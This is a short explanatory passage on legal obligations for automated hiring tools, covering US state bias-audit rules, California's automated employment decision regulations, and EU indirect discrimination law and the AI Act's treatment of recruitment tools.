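A growing number of states and cities are requiring bias audits of hiring tools or enforcing their own disparate-impact standards, according to National Law Review. California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to these systems. Under the rules, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, is relevant when someone brings a claim. A company that hires nationally may therefore still need to compare selection rates, whatever the federal agencies do.

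European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths threshold, so courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and requires that their training data be examined for possible bias, but it does not require equal selection rates.
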